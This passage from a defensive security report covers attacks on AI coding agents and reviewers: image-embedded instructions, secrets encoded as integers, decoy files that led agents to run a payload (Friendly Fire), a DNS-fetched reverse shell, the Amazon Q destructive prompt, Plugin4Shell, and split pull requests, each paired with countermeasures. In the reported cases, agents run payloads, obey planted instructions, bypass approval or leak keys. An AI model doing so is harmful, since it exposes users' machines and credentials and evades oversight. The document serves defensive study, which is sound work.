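Repeated runs of one attack also measure only how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs, not how it responds to a different instruction, a different task or a longer session in which the convention looks more relevant. For Claude Code, its response to such changes is probably the larger uncertainty, because a thousand clean runs with the same image wouldn't resolve it. Vendors also update their harnesses and models often, so a result from July 2026 may not hold for the next version.

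### Reviewing an instruction file with everything it refers to

The pull request contained both halves of the Ghostcommit payload, so a check that treated AGENTS.md and the image as one document would have had the whole instruction as input.

To do this, a program starts from the repository as it would look after the merge and lists its instruction files. It collects every path those files mention, whether as a link, an image, an import or a bare file name. It opens those files, collects the paths in them, and continues until it finds no new ones. Formally, if *I* is the set of instruction files and ref(*f*) is the set of files that *f* refers to, the program computes the smallest set *B* that contains *I* and all of ref(*f*) for every *f* in *B*.

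Suppose AGENTS.md tells agents to read docs/build.md, and that page displays docs/build.png. *B* then contains all three files. If a pull request changes any of them, the reviewer should receive all three, even if the diff shows only the image. Otherwise someone could replace the image, and the reviewer wouldn't see the already approved text that directs agents to it. If the check can't read a file in *B*, it should block the merge and request human review, because CodeRabbit's default settings wrongly let such a file pass.

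The program will miss some references. A sentence like "follow the build diagram" gives no path, although a language model could probably work out which file it means. A linked web page can also change after the review. The set of referenced files can grow large, because an instruction file that mentions the README may bring in most of the documentation. A maintainer could limit how many links the program follows, as long as it reports where it stopped.

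Banning images from *B* would be simpler. Instructions for a language model can be written as text, which every check can read, and build guides for agents probably rarely need diagrams. A project can keep its diagrams for people and leave them out of the instruction files. Hyrax suggests a weaker rule, similar to the one a careful project would use for its automated build workflows. It requires a person to review changes to instruction files and any new binary file in a folder those files refer to, which works if the reviewer opens the image.

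A ban on references doesn't stop an agent from opening an image for another reason. For example, it might open a screenshot it finds while looking through the documentation. The checks therefore still need a way to read images.

### Reading the picture that the model receives

Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into characters, takes less compute than other ways of reading an image. A program can then run the same checks on those characters as on any other text. This would probably have caught Ghostcommit, because the words in the PNG were plainly visible.

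OCR wouldn't catch everything. DeepKeep found that text with a skewed or distorted perspective could defeat OCR-based scanners while the models still read it correctly. White text on a white background also got past security scanning. OCR can therefore miss text that the agent reads. A vision model (a language model that also takes images) should miss less of it, and ideally it would be similar to the model inside the agent.

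The image that the check receives may also differ from the one the agent's model receives. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that AI systems often shrink large images before passing them to the model. Each pixel in the smaller image comes from one or more pixels in the original, so an attacker can make an image whose text appears only after it is shrunk. Trail of Bits used such images to extract data from several systems, including Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent.

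A check should therefore resize the image the way the harness does before reading it. A project whose contributors use several agents may need to examine each image at several sizes, including the original.

A vision model that reads the image also reads the attacker's instructions and may follow them, so it should have no tools and no access to secrets, and it should output only a transcription or a verdict. ASSET built a detection tool that passes images to a small vision model, and a later section covers the tool's performance.

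### Decoding the agent's output

The remaining place to catch Ghostcommit is the commit that carries the numbers. Before the secret scan, a program can parse the new code and find every list or tuple of, say, 20 or more integers between 0 and 255. It converts each sequence into bytes and checks whether the result is readable text. For example, the tuple `(107, 101, 121)` becomes "key". The program then passes any readable text to the ordinary secret scanner, which can once again recognize a credential by its format.

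The second step rules out most harmless tables of numbers. Of the 256 possible byte values, 98 are printable ASCII characters, tabs or line breaks. The chance that 20 random bytes all fall in this group is (98/256)²⁰, or about 5 in a billion. A table of temperatures between 40 and 100 would decode to printable nonsense, but the secret scanner is unlikely to find a credential in it.

The timing of the scan matters more than the decoding. Anyone can read a commit on a public repository as soon as the developer pushes it, even on a branch still waiting for review. If the scanner runs during review, an attacker may already have copied the secrets by the time it finds them, and the developer then has to replace every credential in the file. The scan has to run on the developer's machine before the push, or on the server before it accepts the push.

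A decoder also recognises only the encodings that its author thought of. Guan's leak used Base64 and ASSET's used integers, and there are many others. A check on the developer's own machine can read the .env file, so it can search for those particular values in each encoding it supports, rather than for anything that resembles a credential.

Hyrax proposes flagging any long array of integers near a build constant, without decoding it. It says its own product would flag such an array, but publishes no detection or false-positive rate. The rule would presumably also flag some ordinary lookup tables.

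Monitoring which files the agent reads avoids the encoding problem. Hyrax and Rankiteo both recommend an alert when an agent opens .env during a task unrelated to configuration. The alert works whatever form the secrets later take, and it would have recorded the attempt that Opus cleaned up. It would also produce false alarms, since an agent investigating a failed database connection may have a good reason to open the file. A project can further reduce the damage by keeping long-lived credentials out of the working folder and having programs fetch temporary ones when they run, as Hyrax also advises.

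None of these measures for secrets would have caught the login system in DeepKeep's test, because it was ordinary code and no secret had to leave the developer's machine. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to notice that the developer had asked for an information page and received a way to log in as an administrator.

### The vendors' defaults after the disclosure

ASSET notified the makers of the affected tools before publishing, according to Antipov. On 26 July, two weeks after publication, Hyrax still described CodeRabbit as excluding PNG files by default. Neither account includes a vendor's reply or an announcement of a fix.

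A maintainer can easily repeat the labelled-image test on a private repository with no real secrets by opening a pull request with a picture whose text any reviewer ought to object to, then checking whether the AI reviewer mentions it. Projects that use CodeRabbit can remove the exclusion from their configuration, but they should run the test again afterwards, because including a file in the review doesn't guarantee that the model receives it as an image.

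## Decoy files and check settings changed by the contributor

The Ghostcommit pull request included a validator and an incident report whose only purpose was to make an odd convention look established. Supporting files like these are more dangerous when the payload is a compiled program, because few reviewers can read one. *Double Agents*, published on 8 July 2026 by the AI Now Institute, a US AI policy organization, presents an attack that depends on such files. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf devised the attack, which they call Friendly Fire and which targets coding agents that a user has asked to look for security problems.

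### The Friendly Fire test

Milanov and Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a compiled program that contained the payload. To make the program look legitimate, they added a script that appeared to run well-known code-checking tools, a README that recommended the script as a routine security check, and the source code of a real, harmless security checker with the same name as the program. The script, not geopy's own code, launched the program.

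They then asked an agent to perform security testing on the folder. The agent examined the files, treated them as safe and ran the payload without asking the user. According to the AI Now Institute, this worked with the following products and models.

| Product | Versions | Models | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 | Auto-mode |
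| Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

In both modes, a classifier approves commands that seem safe, so the harness interrupts the user less often. AI Now calls the setup "out-of-the-box" because it needed no plugins or extra configuration files, but The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) points out that users must turn these modes on.

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. They repeated it "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate, so readers can't use the results to rank the models. They added the source file because they assumed that Claude Code would distrust the program without it, but they don't report testing the attack without the file, so its contribution is unclear.

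In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match the source file, and in others Sonnet 5 noticed that neither file belonged to the official geopy project. Both models ran the program anyway. Reading the files more carefully wouldn't have helped in those runs, because the models had already found the discrepancy and nothing made them stop. A simple script that compares the files and blocks on a mismatch would have done better.

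AI Now informed both vendors, although the attack falls outside their disclosure policies. Its report includes no reply from either, and neither had replied to ITPro when it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*. OpenAI did respond to a different attack on Codex, which used AGENTS.md. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that OpenAI hardened its repository workflows and documented the file as untrusted input. The label is accurate but odd, because the file's purpose is to give the agent instructions.

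AI Now concludes that better models can't fix the problem. It advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. In its policy brief, it adds that human approval isn't enough, because people under time pressure stop examining what they approve. Eljan Mahammadli of the AI company Polygraf AI agrees that better models can't fix the problem, but disagrees that the attack discredits AI for defensive work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames set-ups that combine untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment, with only a classifier as protection. His distinction is useful for pull requests because an AI reviewer can comment on a contributor's program without being able to run it.

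### How the attack would look in a pull request

AI Now tested a third-party library in a local folder, not a pull request. The test had no diff and no separate reviewer, so the results don't show how often an AI reviewer would approve the same files.

A human reviewer would probably have an easier job than the agents did. The diff would show a Go source file and a compiled program added together to a Python library, and someone who knows geopy would presumably ask why it needs them. But OWASP's rule of flagging changes to instruction files wouldn't necessarily help, since README.md isn't usually counted as one. A README also doesn't trigger the folder-trust warning that Claude Code shows for some configuration files.

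An AI reviewer with tools could be at greater risk. Microsoft (2026) notes that some reviewers built on Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action can modify files and create commits from the machine that runs the project's automated checks. If such a reviewer can also run the contributor's script, the payload may cause harm before anyone decides whether to merge the pull request.

### Why a matching source file proves nothing

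A check goes wrong here when it treats the presence of a source file as proof of what the compiled program does. The file is evidence only to the extent that harmless contributions include one more often than harmful contributions do. In terms of odds:

odds of harm after seeing the file = odds before × P(file | harmful) / P(file | harmless).

Suppose 90% of harmless contributions with a compiled program include its source. An attacker can easily copy harmless source code, so perhaps 90% of harmful contributions include some too. The ratio of the harmful rate to the harmless rate is then 1, and a reviewer can't use the presence of source code to distinguish the two. If attackers learn that a check counts source files in a contribution's favor, they may include them more reliably than honest contributors do, which would raise the ratio above 1. A missing source file is still a good reason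 to reject the program.

Tests and documents can mislead a reviewer in the same way.

| Supporting file | What its presence leaves open | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Source file beside a program | Whether the program came from it | Build the source and compare |
| Passing test | Whether it tests the risky behaviour | Read its assertions and run the project's existing tests |
| Incident report | Whether the incident happened | Look for records made outside the pull request |
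| README recommending a script | Whether the script is safe or necessary | Read everything the script starts, and ask a maintainer |

### Building the program and comparing hashes

For a compiled program, the check can build its own copy from the source under review and compare it with the contributor's copy:

1. Prepare a fresh container or virtual machine with the compiler and dependencies, at versions the project has already chosen. Give it no credentials, and disconnect it from the network.
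2. Copy in the source from the exact commit under review.
3. Build the program with a command that the project has approved.
4. Calculate the SHA-256 hash of the new program and of the committed one, and compare the two.

SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called a hash. Identical files always produce the same hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same one. Comparing two files byte by byte works just as well when both are available, but a project can keep the hash and use it later to check another copy.

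The isolation matters because build scripts can run any commands the contributor chooses. AI Now cautions that sandboxes can also fail, citing two vulnerabilities from 2026 in Claude Code's sandbox. Keeping credentials off the build machine prevents an attacker who controls the build from stealing them there.

If rebuilding the source in the same build environment produces an exact copy of the committed program, a reviewer who has read the source knows what went into that program. The source may still be malicious, and a compromised compiler could insert the same hidden code into both the rebuilt and committed copies. The match also covers only the compared file, not another program that a script fetches at run time.

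In Friendly Fire, the harmless source would have produced a program with a different hash from the payload's, so the check would have blocked the contribution without any analysis of what the payload did.

### Innocent mismatches

A mismatch doesn't prove malice, because compilers may write the build time or the developer's folder name into the program, and two versions of the same compiler can translate identical source differently. Changing one byte gives a completely different hash, so comparing hashes can't show whether the difference is a changed date or a backdoor.

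In Go, an honest contributor's compiled program normally has a different hash from a copy rebuilt from the reviewed commit. When a developer builds a program inside a Git repository, Go's build tool normally records the current commit's identifier in it. The contributor has to build the program before making the commit that adds it, so their copy contains an earlier identifier than the rebuilt one. The option `-buildvcs=false` leaves the identifier out, and `-trimpath` removes the folder names.

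Projects can prevent many other mismatches by pinning the compiler version and setting `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a variable that many build tools use in place of the current time. If the copies still differ, a tool such as diffoscope can unpack them and show where. Until someone explains the difference, the check should report the program as unverified and block the merge. The maintainers can instead discard the contributor's copy and use their own build.

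### Signed build records and a ban on committed programs

A signed build record can help when exact rebuilding is impractical. A build service compiles the program and signs a statement containing the source commit, the build instructions and the program's hash. Anyone who receives the program can check the signature, compare the hash and confirm that the record lists the expected repository and commit. GitHub can issue these records for programs built with GitHub Actions.

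With the record, the verifier trusts the build service instead of building the program a second time. The verifier must also check which repository and workflow built the program, because a contributor can get a valid record for a malicious program built in their own repository. A signature made with the contributor's own key shows only who signed the file.

For most projects, it is simpler to ban compiled programs from pull requests and build them from source after the merge. The check should examine file contents, since Linux programs often have no file extension. Linux programs normally begin with the bytes `7F 45 4C 46`, and Windows programs begin with `MZ`. As with invisible characters, an allow-list is safer than a list of forbidden formats. The project can permit the binary files it needs, such as fonts and images, and send any others to a person for review.

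Some exceptions are legitimate. Many Java projects commit a small program called the Gradle wrapper, which downloads and starts their build tool. Gradle publishes the hashes of genuine wrappers, so a check can compare the committed file's hash with the official list without rebuilding the file.

A ban wouldn't stop a contributor from recommending a harmful plain-text script in a README. For agents already running, The Hacker News suggests watching for any script or program that an agent runs only because of instructions in documentation. That would have caught Friendly Fire, though it would probably also flag many ordinary set-up scripts.

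### Settings that hide findings

A contributor can also change the settings that determine what a check reads or reports. Narrowing the check's input, R, can enlarge the reading difference, A ∖ R.

A contributor can hide new code from a scanner by changing the scanner's ignore list. Semgrep, for example, skips paths listed in `.semgrepignore`. If a pull request adds a folder and an entry that excludes it, Semgrep can report no findings without scanning the new code. The pull request page may then show the same green tick as it would after a full scan.

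A suppression comment leaves the code in R but hides a finding. For example, `# nosec` stops Bandit, a Python scanner, from reporting a problem on that line. The project can't take these comments from another branch because they are part of the contributed code. It can instead run the scanner with suppression turned off (`--ignore-nosec` in Bandit, `--disable-nosem` in Semgrep) and compare the findings with those of a normal run.

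If the project already hides 40 findings and the pull request hides one more, the reviewer should see the new one along with its comment. The check has to compare the hidden findings rather than count them, because a pull request that removes one hidden finding and adds another leaves the total at 40.

A file called CODEOWNERS lists who must approve changes to particular files. GitHub reads it from the branch that would receive the changes, so a contributor can't remove a pull request's required reviewers by editing CODEOWNERS in that same pull request. But once someone merges an edit that weakens the rules, the weaker rules apply to later pull requests, so CODEOWNERS should also list an owner for itself.

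Workflow files, which define a project's automated checks, need the same protection. GitHub's `pull_request` trigger runs the contributor's version of these files, so the contributor can alter or remove a scan. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends requiring approval before workflows from any outside contributor run. It warns against requiring approval only for first-time contributors, because an attacker can get past that rule by first having a typo fix accepted. The maintainer still has to review the workflow changes before approving the run.

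### Where AI reviewers get their instructions

Since 17 July 2026, Copilot code review has followed the contributor's version of its instructions instead of the target branch's version. GitHub made the change so that teams could test new instructions before merging them. According to GitHub's documentation, the change applies to repository instructions, agent instructions and skills.

Contributors can now help write the standards for reviewing their own code. This is convenient for a team whose members trust one another, but it is a poor default for a public project, where a contributor may be a stranger. The GitHub release that made this change also put the reviewer behind a firewall by default. The firewall limits what a manipulated reviewer can send out, but it doesn't protect the review's conclusions, and it doesn't yet work on machines that customers run themselves.

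Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service that gives REVIEW.md even more influence by inserting it into every review agent's system prompt at the highest priority. The file can list paths and kinds of findings to leave out. The service doesn't expand imports or read the files that REVIEW.md refers to, which helps the defender because a person can inspect the whole instruction in one place.

The service's findings don't block a merge, and in the process Anthropic describes, a code owner must still approve the change. Suppressing the AI reviewer's findings therefore isn't enough to get code merged, although a busy code owner may look less closely after seeing "no issues".

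A maintainer can find out which branch supplies REVIEW.md by opening a pull request that adds an instruction to the file to start the review summary with a distinctive but harmless line. If that line appears, the service used the contributor's version.

Anthropic's GitHub Action had a related problem, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The Action loaded agent settings from the contributor's branch, and these settings could run commands, which exposed the workflow's secrets. Version 1.0.74 restores `.claude/` and `.mcp.json` from the target branch before Claude Code starts. OSV published the entry on 16 July, one day before GitHub began reading Copilot's review instructions from the contributor's branch instead of the target branch. Review instructions are less dangerous than settings that start programs, but both let the contributor configure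 the check.

### Loading settings from the target branch

A safer check uses two copies of the repository. It takes its rules, ignore lists and reviewer instructions from the target branch, and treats the contributor's copy only as material to examine. It also lists any changes to those settings separately from the rest of the diff, shows the findings each change would hide, and requests the settings owner's approval for each change.

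This inconveniences honest contributors. If someone adds a folder of generated code and a sensible ignore entry for it, the scan will fail because the entry has no effect until it is merged. The project can merge the settings change first, in its own pull request. It can also run the check with both versions of the settings and show both results, but use only the target branch's version to decide whether the pull request can merge. That would preserve the testing GitHub wanted without letting contributors relax their own review.

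Copilot's reviewer doesn't work this way by default, but a maintainer can get a similar result by copying the contributor's changes to a new branch, restoring every instruction file and skill from the target branch, and requesting the review there. A person then has to review the excluded instruction changes.

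## Content that arrives after the review

Taking a check's settings from the target branch doesn't help if the harmful content isn't in the contribution. In a June 2026 demonstration, a setup script fetched its payload from the internet after an agent started it. In July 2025, a build script replaced a file in Amazon's coding assistant just before release. In September 2026, researchers showed that four coding agents could install plugin code that differed from the version someone had reviewed.

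### A setup script that takes commands from DNS

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe a repository they made for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. Its setup notes list two steps: installing Python packages and running an initialisation command. Anyone who skips the second step gets an error message that names the command. The command starts a shell script that looks up a DNS record and runs the text in it.

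Computers use DNS to find the network address behind a name such as example.com. A domain's owner can also publish free text in a DNS TXT record. Tom's Hardware points out that email relies heavily on these records, so a script that reads one looks ordinary. 0DIN's record held an encoded command that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the developer's machine.

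Hall and Engelbrecht asked Claude Code to get the project running. It installed the packages, got the error and ran the command suggested in the error message. This gave the attacker the developer's permissions and any API keys in the environment, while the terminal showed two lines of routine setup output. The post doesn't specify the model, the permission mode or the number of runs.

Claude Code never read the payload, which went straight to the shell, so the payload falls outside the reading difference defined earlier. The same logic still applies, because a check limited to the repository can't determine what a DNS record will return later. Looking up the record during review wouldn't be enough, because the attacker can change it at any time without a commit.

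Scanners and code reviewers can't see the final command, but the script that fetches and runs it is in the repository as plain text. Hall and Engelbrecht print that script in their post, yet they conclude that "no scanner would ever catch" the malicious code and no human reviewer would ever see it. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* and The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* both repeat this claim.

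### Tracing the path from the network to a shell

The data-flow analysis that finds SQL injection can find this path too, with a different source and sink. The source is any command that reads from the network, such as `dig`, which queries DNS, or `curl`, which downloads from a web address. The sink is any command that runs text as code, such as `bash -c` or `eval`. In 0DIN's script, the trace goes like this:

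1. `dig` requests the TXT record, and the scanner marks the output as outside data.
2. `tr` removes the quotation marks. This doesn't make the text safe, so the mark stays.
3. The script stores the result in a variable, which inherits the mark.
4. The script checks that the variable isn't empty, which again changes nothing.
5. `bash -c` runs the variable's contents. Marked data has reached a sink, so the scanner raises an alert.

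All five steps are in one shell file, so the scanner doesn't need to interpret the setup notes, the error message or the Python package that led the agent there. Hall and Engelbrecht stress the number of steps between Claude Code's decision and the reverse shell. That separation probably helped to fool the agent, but it makes no difference to a program that examines every shell file in the repository.

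They also argue that static analysis finds only a DNS lookup. That might be true of a scanner that matches single commands, but they don't name any scanner that they ran on the repository, so their claim, like the trace above, is reasoning and not a test result. Whether a particular product would raise the alert depends on whether it follows values through shell scripts and whether its developers thought of DNS as a source. They had reason to, because Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how an attacker who had hijacked the agent could leak API keys through DNS requests until Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025.

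A person reading the script can also reject the pull request without knowing what the record contains. A setup step that runs whatever a stranger chooses to publish is reason enough, even if the record is harmless today.

### Why ordinary installers trigger the rule

The official installation instructions for the Rust language and for Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, download a script and run it in a shell. A network-to-shell rule flags both. A broader rule that covers package installation will flag far more, including the first setup step in 0DIN's own repository. Cyber Security News (2026) describes a security plugin for Claude Code that the broader rule would also flag, because on first run it creates a Python environment and installs Anthropic's agent toolkit into it.

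Harmful and harmless installers can have the same data flow, so the rule can't tell them apart by data flow alone. They differ in who controls the address, which is hard for a scanner to judge. A scanner can more easily check whether the content can change after review. A careful script downloads a file, calculates its SHA-256 hash, and stops if that differs from the hash written in the script. If the scanner treats data that passes this check as safe, it will flag only downloads that can change. The reviewer still has to read the file that the hash identifies, since an attacker can also write in the hash of a malicious file.

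Alerting only on new paths, found by scanning both the target branch and the pull request and comparing the results, also helps. A project with an old installer then doesn't get the same alert every day. Suppose 40 of 10,000 pull requests add a new path without a hash check, and 4 of those are harmful. Precision is only 10%, but maintainers can probably read 40 short scripts.

Hall and Engelbrecht want the agent to show what a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. Showing the script alone would have revealed the lookup and the shell. Showing the fetched text is harder because a server can give a different answer the second time, so the harness would have to save the text it displayed and run that copy. It's simpler to run unfamiliar setup steps in a container that has no credentials and can reach only the package registries. Such a container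 would block the direct query that 0DIN's script made to an outside DNS server, as well as the outgoing connection that the reverse shell needed.

### How a destructive prompt got into Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs as an extension to Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository. The code was then automatically included in version 1.84.0.

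A second bulletin from AWS (2025) describes how the attacker could bypass review. CodeBuild, Amazon's automated build service, could build a pull request as soon as it arrived, and the contributor's code could then extract the repository's token from the build machine's memory. With the token, the attacker could commit to the repository directly, without a reviewer's approval. Early accounts had blamed a careless review. 404 Media, which broke the story, reported the attacker's claim to have simply submitted a pull request, and Koi, a company that monitors software marketplaces, wrote that a malicious pull request was merged because no one caught it.

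AWS's account is more credible because AWS could examine its own systems, but outsiders can't confirm all of it. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told The Stack that the commit that extracted the token was still unknown.

Later events are easier to check. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* compiles the following history from public GitHub records. Times are in UTC.

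| July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13th, 19:26 | A second account adds a harmless-looking backup file |
| 13th, 19:41 | An automation account creates a tag called "stability" |
| 13th, 20:10 | The attacker's account puts the destructive prompt in the backup file |
| 13th, 20:30 | The attacker's account adds a downloader to the packaging script on the main branch |
| 17th, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
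| 18th, 23:21 | A pull request removes the downloader |
| 19th, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |

A tag is a name that points to a commit. The downloader fetched the backup file from the "stability" tag and wrote it over one of the extension's source files, so the prompt never had to be on the main branch. Koi says the dangerous version, 1.84.0, circulated for five days, but that count starts at the commit. The version was the latest release for about 31 hours.

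### What a reviewer could have read

Someone who reviewed the main branch before the release would have seen a new function that downloaded a file and replaced part of the extension with it, but not the prompt. The function was part of a build-script change that Koi puts at 67 lines. It did this only in production builds, so ordinary tests ran on the original file. The attacker had also copied the commit message from an unrelated fix for the editor's suggestions. A reviewer who compared the message with the change would have had good reason to ask questions, but there is no public evidence that anyone reviewed the commit before it shipped.

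Koi says the file came from a repository the attacker controlled, but the code it quotes points to AWS's own repository. A scanner rule that trusted the project's own addresses would therefore have passed the download. The network-to-shell rule would also have missed it, because the downloaded text went into a source file. To catch it, that rule must also treat any file that the build will compile or package as a sink.

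A more dependable check compares the source files with the commit after the build has prepared them. `git diff --exit-code HEAD` returns an error if any tracked file has changed, and it would presumably have caught the overwritten file. The check has to run in the real production build, because the downloader did nothing elsewhere, and it should run from outside the packaging script, which the attacker had edited. Some legitimate builds rewrite tracked files, such as to insert a version number, and those projects would have to list the expected changes. Building without a network connection, as a project would when rebuilding a compiled program to check it, would have stopped the download.

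### Whether the prompt ran

AWS reported that a syntax error kept the malicious code from executing. According to *CodeBreach*, a report by the security company Wiz on a related flaw in CodeBuild, the code did execute on users' machines but failed. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains how both accounts can be roughly right. The injected code ran whenever the extension started, but the error stopped it from successfully calling Amazon Q's command-line agent. The agent therefore apparently never received the prompt, which told it to delete files and cloud resources. The call would also have switched off the agent's requests for approval.

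AWS concluded from the code that nothing was deleted, and if the error breaks the call every time, there are no deletions to log. The cloud consultant Corey Quinn, quoted in The Stack, objects that AWS can't know this because the prompt told the agent to keep its log on the user's own machine. His objection would be strong if AWS had relied on customers' logs. Koi's statement that the attack "worked" goes too far. The Stack suspects that the attacker made the error on purpose. Whether or not that's true, AWS's own checks didn't keep the code out of the release.

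Matt Moore, of the software security company Chainguard, told The Stack that branch protection, enforced signatures on commits or short-lived credentials might have prevented the attack. Branch protection can require an approved pull request for every change to the main branch, so a stolen token alone may not be enough to change it. This protection is weaker if the token has administrator rights, as Wiz showed a month later. AWS had restricted automatic builds in four other repositories to trusted accounts, but a faulty filter also accepted any account whose ID number contained a trusted account's number. Wiz used this flaw to steal a token for the repository of AWS's JavaScript library and make itself an administrator there.

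AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours, and AWS (2026) found no sign in its logs that anyone else had used the flaw. AWS had earlier advised against automatically building strangers' pull requests. That seems wise, since even AWS, which wrote the build service, made a mistake in its own list of exceptions.

### Commit hashes and Plugin4Shell

Amazon Q's downloader requested its file by tag, and anyone with enough access can point a tag at a different commit. A commit hash is much harder to redirect. Git calculates a hash for each file, then one for each folder from the names and hashes of its contents. The commit's own hash covers the top folder's hash, the author, the message and the hash of the previous commit. Changing one letter in one file therefore changes every hash above it. The result is normally 40 hexadecimal digits long. (Git's usual hash function, SHA-1, is weaker than SHA-256,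 and researchers have made pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git detects the known technique.)

Commit hashes also help investigators. The security blog mbgsec (2025) could still read the Amazon Q prompt after someone deleted the tag, because GitHub keeps commits available by hash.

Marketplaces for agent plugins pin each reviewed version by recording the hash of the commit that was reviewed, and agents are supposed to install only that commit. Red Hat (2026) warns in its guidance on Claude Code plugins that without a pin or a content hash, users get whatever is on the default branch when they install, so one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs afterwards.

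AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), published on 17 September 2026, showed that pinning a plugin to a commit could fail. AIR, which sells a vetted plugin marketplace, found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. *Plugin4Shell* explains that Git lets a branch have a name that looks like a commit hash, and picks the branch when a name matches both a branch and a commit. Whoever controls a plugin's repository can therefore get the agent to install other code while it still reports the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit but then checked it out under a temporary name that a branch could also have.

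| Agent | Status on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google is retiring it |

IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply that its platform blocks branch and tag names that imitate hashes. AIR answered that Copilot also supports repositories on other hosts. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers do allow such names. GitHub and AIR are both right, and a Copilot user whose plugins all come from GitHub should be at much lower risk. Google advises Gemini CLI users to switch to Antigravity, which doesn't have this kind of pinning. Switching avoids the bug, but users then need another way to keep a plugin at the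 version they reviewed.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves a pin to a newer commit, the agent repeats the faulty checkout without any action by the user. The attacker still needs control of the plugin's repository. AIR argues that such control is common because its earlier research found 925 hijacked skills that had reached 134,000 agents. It also describes the whole chain as proven, but this overstates the evidence because the takeovers and the pinning bypass came from separate pieces of research, and the working exploits against the four agents were AIR's own.

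### Comparing the loaded files with the pin

Constantin describes the fix as a single line. After the checkout, the agent runs `git rev-parse HEAD`, which prints the hash of the commit it has, and aborts unless that hash matches the pin. If the pin starts with `3f9a` and the printed hash starts with `c027`, the agent has the wrong code, whatever name it used to request it.

This is enough to close Plugin4Shell, but HEAD records only which commit Git checked out. If another program edits the plugin's files the next day, HEAD stays the same. A fuller check would run each time, just before the agent loads the plugin:

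1. Take the pinned hash from the marketplace's record, never from the plugin's own folder.
2. Compare all 40 digits with the hash of the checked-out commit.
3. Compare the contents of every file with that commit, and reject any extra file that the plugin could load.
4. Load the plugin only if everything matches.

The agent has to finish these steps before it runs anything from the plugin, including settings that start programs when a session opens.

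The checks cover quite different gaps, so a project can't choose just one.

| Case | Network-to-shell rule | Source files compared with the commit after the build | Loaded files compared with the pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN | Flags the script | No difference | No difference |
| Amazon Q | Misses the downloader without a second sink | Finds the overwritten file | Doesn't apply to a packaged extension |
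| Plugin4Shell | Nothing to flag in the reviewed commit | No build to check | Finds the wrong commit |

A plugin could match its pinned commit and still contain a script like 0DIN's, because the commit hash covers the script but not the text it fetches. The security plugin that installs Anthropic's toolkit on first run is a harmless example of the same gap. For Python packages, pip's `--require-hashes` option narrows this gap. With it, pip installs only packages whose hashes are in the requirements file, which the plugin's commit hash covers.

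## Harmful changes spread over several pull requests

A commit hash can show that an agent loaded exactly what someone reviewed, but it doesn't protect against an attack that reviewers approved one part at a time. Ghostcommit split its payload between two files, but both arrived in the same pull request, so one review could have covered them together. If the parts arrive weeks apart, a reviewer may have approved and forgotten the first by the time the last one arrives.

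*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers detect payloads split in this way. Its benchmark contains 208 attacks on ten open-source projects, each confirmed by running an exploit. The attacks target applications, not coding agents. They break protections such as login rules, permissions and payment checks, and do harm when the program runs, even if no agent reads the repository. The detection rates therefore don't apply directly to instructions planted for an agent, but in both cases the reviewer has to work out what several separate changes do together.

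### The leave-one-out test

For each project, Claude Code agents looked for possible security risks, wrote a complete attack with an exploit, and divided the attack into parts that could pass for ordinary engineering work. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the attack needed every part.

Suppose an application has three safeguards, and any one of them is enough to stop users from reading each other's records. An attacker removes one safeguard in each of three pull requests. The records stay safe after the first two merges, and the third exposes them. Restoring any one safeguard makes them safe again.

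| Parts merged | Software builds and passes its tests | Exploit works |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | No |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | No |
| 1 and 2 | Yes | No |

In symbols, let *S* be the software with all *m* parts merged, and *S*₋ⱼ the same software without part *j*. Let *H* be 1 if the exploit works and 0 if it fails, and let *F* be 1 if the software builds and passes its tests. An attack qualifies only if

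*H*(*S*) = 1 and *F*(*S*) = 1, and

*H*(*S*₋ⱼ) = 0 and *F*(*S*₋ⱼ) = 1 for every *j* from 1 to *m*.

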